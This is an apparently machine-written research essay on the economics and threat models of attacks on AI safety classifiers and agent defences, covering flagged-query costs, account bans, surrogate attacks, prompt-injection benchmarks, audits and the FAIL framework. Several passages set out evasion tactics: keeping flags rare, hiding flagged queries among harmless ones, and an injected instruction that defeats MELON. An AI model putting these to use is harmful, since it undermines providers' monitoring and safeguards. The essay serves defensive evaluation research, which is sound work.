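Most papers on black-box attacks count every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this misses the main cost. A social network hardly cares if someone uploads 1,000 harmless photographs, but it may suspend an account after a few forbidden ones. They therefore count flagged queries, which the classifier judges to be bad, separately from the rest:

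cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag)

One study found that the classifier flagged at least half of the queries in each of five label-only attacks. It estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

An attacker can often get fewer queries flagged by making more unflagged ones. Suppose the attacker wants to find the boundary along a line of 1,000 steps from a harmless image to a forbidden one. Repeated halving takes about ten queries, and the classifier flags around half of them. Starting at the harmless end and moving one step at a time may take 1,000 queries, but the classifier flags only the last. Moving in steps of 32 until a query is flagged, then in single steps from the last unflagged point, takes at most about 64 queries, two of them flagged.

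Debenedetti and colleagues tested this idea on a commercial detector of sexual images. The detector flagged 172 of the 225 queries the original attack needed, but only 79 of the 311 the modified attack needed. If each account lasts for seven flags, the number after which Meta restricted a user for a day, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of 25. For some other attacks, the trade-off was much worse. A modified HopSkipJumpAttack, for example, still caused more than half as many flags as the original and needed at least 350 times as many unflagged queries.

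Attacks on language models may be harder to adapt in this way. Davies and colleagues spend most of their effort checking whether a small change to a prefix improves it, using test cases near the boundary, where some prefixes get through and others don't. Debenedetti and colleagues saw no easy way to reduce the flags from such comparisons, because the attacker would first need to know where the boundary lies.

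### What a search costs with account bans

For a chatbot, we can write the total cost of a search as

total cost = Q · p + (Q · f / b) · A

where Q is the number of queries, p the price of one query, f the share that the provider flags, b the number of flags before it closes an account, and A the cost of a new account. The fraction Q · f / b is the number of accounts lost.

Davies and colleagues paid $330 for 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, or 0.05 cents each. They used accounts exempt from bans, so the second term was zero. The table shows what the same search would cost under hypothetical rules:

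| Share flagged | Flags before a ban | Accounts lost | Cost of queries | Cost of accounts at $1 each | Cost of accounts at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 33,000 | $330 | $33,000 | $660,000 |
| 5% | 10 | 3,300 | $330 | $3,300 | $66,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 330 | $330 | $330 | $6,600 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 7 | $330 | $7 | $140 |

The accounts cost more than the queries when A is greater than p · b / f. That threshold is one cent per account in the first row and $50 in the last. The attack relies on test cases near the boundary, so a flagged share of around half is plausible. The cost then depends mainly on how strictly the provider enforces its rules.

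A increases with identity checks. Chen and colleagues mention linking an account to a valid credit card or phone number, or charging a fee. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that attackers can buy accounts, and Anthropic's report on distillation alleged 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which suggests that a well-funded group can get many. If a check limits the number of accounts, that limit can matter more than their price. Under the rules in the first row, an attacker with 100 accounts could send only 2,000 queries.

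Strict rules can also shut out honest customers. The final version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05% of live traffic. If a company sends 1,000 ordinary requests a day and the classifiers flag them at that rate, it gets a flag about every two days and would lose its account in about three weeks under a ten-flag rule. A provider can avoid this by looking at the share of requests flagged instead of the number of flags, since the attacker's share is 1,000 times as high.

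The attacker could then hide the flagged queries among harmless ones. To bring their share down to 0.05%, the attacker would have to send 660 million queries in total, including the 330,000 flagged ones, at a cost of $330,000. Most of the attacker's money would then go on queries, even if the attacker never lost an account.

Davies and colleagues recommend batch-level monitoring, in which the provider examines many interactions together. Their search should be easy to recognise this way because it sends many versions of nearly the same prompt, and the classifiers flag many of them. But companies also send thousands of prompts built on one template, so similarity alone would cause false alarms. Similarity combined with frequent flags is probably a better sign of an attack. The researchers' accounts were exempt from bans, so the experiment can't show how early a monitor would have stopped them.

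Monitoring can also make an attack less valuable. With accounts at $1, the search in the first row costs about $33 per question if the finished prefix works on 1,000 questions. If the provider notices and updates its classifiers after ten questions, the cost rises to about $3,300 per question.

### Searches the provider can't see

None of this applies to a model on the attacker's own machine, because the attacker has no account to lose and the developer can't see the queries, reduce the feedback or update the copy. Releasing the weights therefore reveals most of the design and leaves the developer unable to limit the number of queries.

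A surrogate gives someone attacking a closed model the same privacy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence can't detect attacks prepared entirely offline, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that such attacks raise no flags during the search, though they succeed less often. If an attacker prepares 50 suffixes on an open-weight model and the provider flags every one, they lose five accounts under a ten-flag rule, compared with 33,000 for the direct search.

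But the attacker needs a suitable surrogate. Anyone can practise on a downloaded language model, but Anthropic's classifiers are not available to outsiders, and the probe in the new system reads the activations of Claude itself. An attacker could train an imitation on the classifiers' decisions, much as Papernot and colleagues copied an image classifier. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) points out that this method produces highly similar queries, which a stateful defence may detect. To teach the imitation what the classifiers block, the attacker must also send them examples that they will flag.

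## How much knowledge should a safety test give its attacker?

Anyone who tests a defence has to decide what the attacker in the test knows and how hard they may try. Some tests give attackers advantages that real attackers lack. Davies and colleagues attacked from accounts exempt from bans, and Anthropic gave the participants in its public test an automatic grader. Some researchers think tests should give attackers these kinds of advantages, because a defence that stops only weak attackers may fail as soon as someone tries harder. Others think tests should copy real attackers, who seldom use the methods in research papers.

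### Assuming a strong attacker

Part of the case for testing against strong attackers comes from experience. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and got past seven of them. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language models are now even weaker than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago. Many developers try their defence on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or run a general attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence.

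Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Three add instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model, four use a separate filter, and two rely on information hidden from the attacker. The researchers drew on four families of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning (which rewards an attacker model for successful prompts), a search in which a model rewrites the best prompts so far, and human attackers. For each defence, they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most developers had reported success rates near zero.

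They ran many of the tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and a calendar while an attacker hides instructions in the text that the tools return. The table compares the benchmark's fixed attack with the search, which could send up to 800 queries per case:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
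|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who used only that attack to test defences on that model could have concluded that any of them worked perfectly.

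The search succeeded more than 90% of the time only on some models. It never did so on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate the user's instructions from outside text, reduced its success rate from 75% to 47%. PIGuard, a filter, resisted the search best on Gemini, but the agent then completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 74% without it.

Readers can't use the 12 success rates to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each developer's own test procedure and used different benchmarks. They tested two defences against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much of it an attacker would need.

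The study also doesn't measure how much each level of access helps an attacker. The researchers defined three levels, but used gradients against only one defence, an optimised safety prompt called RPO. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement learning attack 98%. The researchers still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

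### Skill without knowledge

The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They didn't know which model they were attacking or that it might have a defence. The people and the search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each one, while the search succeeded on 69%.

That comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each case and the search ran once. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a skilled person who knew little about the target could match a program with a large query budget, so a test that gives its attacker every technical detail may be weak if nobody skilled takes part.

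Average success rates from such a competition are a poor measure of how well a defence works. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without a defence and 23.8% of the time with PromptGuard in front of it. A filter that can only block messages shouldn't make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who took part or how much they had already learned.

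### Matching real attackers

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose. According to the slides for their 2023 talk, they searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that used a deep-learning detector for phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

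They also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied only on their expertise in phishing. The winner had the better attack by the contest's rules, but an attacker who values their own time might prefer the third-place team's.

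Research papers rarely count the money and effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among the 1,549 papers at the top four security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues add in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model alone when in practice it is part of a larger system. For instance, Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop attacks that need many queries.

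The evidence about gradients has gaps. The phishing sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any page the detector confidently accepted, which a good gradient attack might produce. Apruzzese and colleagues concede in their slides that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. The evidence also predates public jailbreak suffixes. Someone who copies one from the internet computes no gradients but benefits from those a researcher computed.

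An attacker without gradients can also use most of a gradient attack's method. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who follows the same strategy as GCG but picks candidates at random before choosing the best. In other settings, even querying the model is unrealistic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that network intrusion detection systems aren't designed for outsiders to query, and considers blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, the most practical attack.

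How strong the attacker in a safety test should be depends on how much harm a single failure can do. A spam filter that stops nearly all ordinary spammers is useful even if an expert can beat it, and Apruzzese and colleagues rightly see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge. But if a classifier blocks access to information about weapons, one expert can do lasting damage by finding a universal jailbreak and sharing it with people who could not have found it themselves. Testers of that classifier should therefore assume a strong attacker, even if most users are harmless and most attackers are amateurs.

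### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor checks whether a system meets a standard or a developer's claims. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, observed that outside audits of leading closed models had mainly used black-box access, as far as the public knew. They object that auditors with this access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

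With the weights, auditors can compute gradients, look for internal signs of a problem and fine-tune the model to see what it still knows. For language models, gradients are the weakest reason to give auditors the weights, because they are unreliable for text. Fine-tuning is a much better reason. Che and colleagues recovered far more supposedly forgotten knowledge by changing a model's weights or activations than by attacking its inputs.

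Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, code and the developer's internal test results. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can test other things.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum and are more cautious about giving auditors more. Greater access brings auditors closer to being able to rebuild the system, and a leak could expose trade secrets, private data or weaknesses that attackers could use. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model, so auditors can apply the same test to several companies and repeat it after an update. Knowing the training data or the code isn't enough to determine how the finished model behaves, since the same data can produce very different models.

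They propose treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor first fixes the claim and the acceptable error rates, then works out how much evidence is needed. Suppose a developer claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeed. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, 3,000 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time, so 3,000 failures would be good evidence for the claim. But the evidence covers only attempts like those the auditor made. An attacker looks for unusual inputs that the auditor's sample may not include, which is largely why Casper and colleagues want white-box access.

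The disagreement is partly about security, and Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk of leaks:

- Auditors could run white-box tools through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They could first develop their tests on a mock version of the model.
- Auditors could work at the developer's premises, as inspectors of nuclear facilities do.
- Contracts and laws could bind auditors to confidentiality, as in finance.

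An API of this kind needs careful design, because some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always enough and that auditors may also need, for example, logprobs. But they think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process.

### When testers get special access

If a tester's attack fails despite special access, the result is more reassuring than if an ordinary customer had failed. If the attack succeeds, we still don't know whether an ordinary customer could have done the same.

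Davies and colleagues, for example, were exempt from bans when they tested Anthropic's classifiers. They showed that an automated search could find a weakness in the classifiers, but not that a customer could have finished the search before Anthropic closed their account.

Testers may also examine a model with its safeguards switched off. The result describes the model alone, or the product after its safeguards have failed. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, for example, stopped most of the machine-written jailbreaks that worked on the unguarded model. The success rate without the classifiers would overstate the danger of the guarded product, but readers who saw only the rate with them couldn't tell how much the product's safety depended on them.

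Participants in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues had the subtler advantage of watching the agent's reasoning and tool use as it responded to their text. An attacker who hides an instruction in a stranger's email normally sees neither. The researchers didn't repeat the competition without this view, so we can't tell how many of the successful attacks depended on it.

### Two ways to describe an attacker

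A label such as "black-box" doesn't convey such differences. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, noticed that one paper's black-box attacker knew every feature of the target, while another's saw only the raw data. Their FAIL model describes an attacker by four items:

- **Features.** Which features can the attacker read?
- **Algorithm.** What does the attacker know about the learning algorithm and its parameters?
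- **Instances.** Which training examples does the attacker have?
- **Leverage.** Which features can the attacker change, and what else changes as a result?

Separating features from leverage is useful because an attacker may know something without being able to change it. Šrndić and Laskov's attacker, for example, could change only about half of the PDFrate features they could read. In a prompt injection, the attacker may know or guess the user's request but can write only the text that a tool returns. Suciu and colleagues also found that an earlier evasion attack worked less well than its original test had suggested when they limited the attacker on all these dimensions.

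FAIL mentions queries only as a possible limit on the attacker's budget and has no separate item for feedback. Suya and colleagues make both central to their scheme for attacks on image classifiers, along with the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data.

Suya and colleagues sorted 164 attacks in this way and found that researchers had neglected some combinations. In one neglected case, the attacker sees the scores of only the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues built a better attack for this case than any earlier one, but it still did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. Since an attacker can always ignore the scores, the weaker result reflects how little work had gone into using them. Success rates at different levels of knowledge therefore partly measure how much research each level has received.

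They also recommend comparing attacks by running time. Researchers often give each attack the same number of steps, but a fast attack can take more steps in the same time and may then succeed more often.

### What a test should state

Neither scheme was made for chatbots with several safeguards, but together they cover most of what a reader needs to know. Readers also need to know the models' settings. For example, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* switched off the target models' reasoning to compare them under the same conditions, so its results may not hold for customers who leave reasoning on.

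Nasr and colleagues varied what the attacker knew when they tested MELON. MELON runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON raises an alarm, because the action probably came from hidden instructions and not from the user.

| What a test should state | MELON on Llama 3.3 70B |
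|---|---|
| The target and its active safeguards | An agent with MELON as its only added defence |
| What counts as success | The agent carries out the attacker's task in a simulated workplace |
| What the attacker can write | Text that a tool returns, but not the user's request |
| What the attacker knows at the start | Nothing about MELON in one version, its full design in the other |
| What each query returns | The agent's output, which a critic model also scores from 1 to 10 |
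| Query limit | 800 per case |
| Monitoring and bans | None |
| Success rate | 76% without knowledge of the design, 95% with it |
| Cost to honest users | Almost none: the agent completed 58% of legitimate tasks, compared with 57% without MELON |

Knowing the design raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. The informed attacker soon found that the hidden instructions could tell the agent to ignore them whenever it was only summarising. The uninformed attacker sometimes found, by chance, text that worked only in the first run. Nasr and colleagues report that results vary a lot between runs of the search, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

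Both versions assume the attacker can test hundreds of messages on the agent and see how it responds. An attacker who can plant only one message in a stranger's calendar, and never sees what the agent does with it, might do much worse even if they knew MELON's full design.
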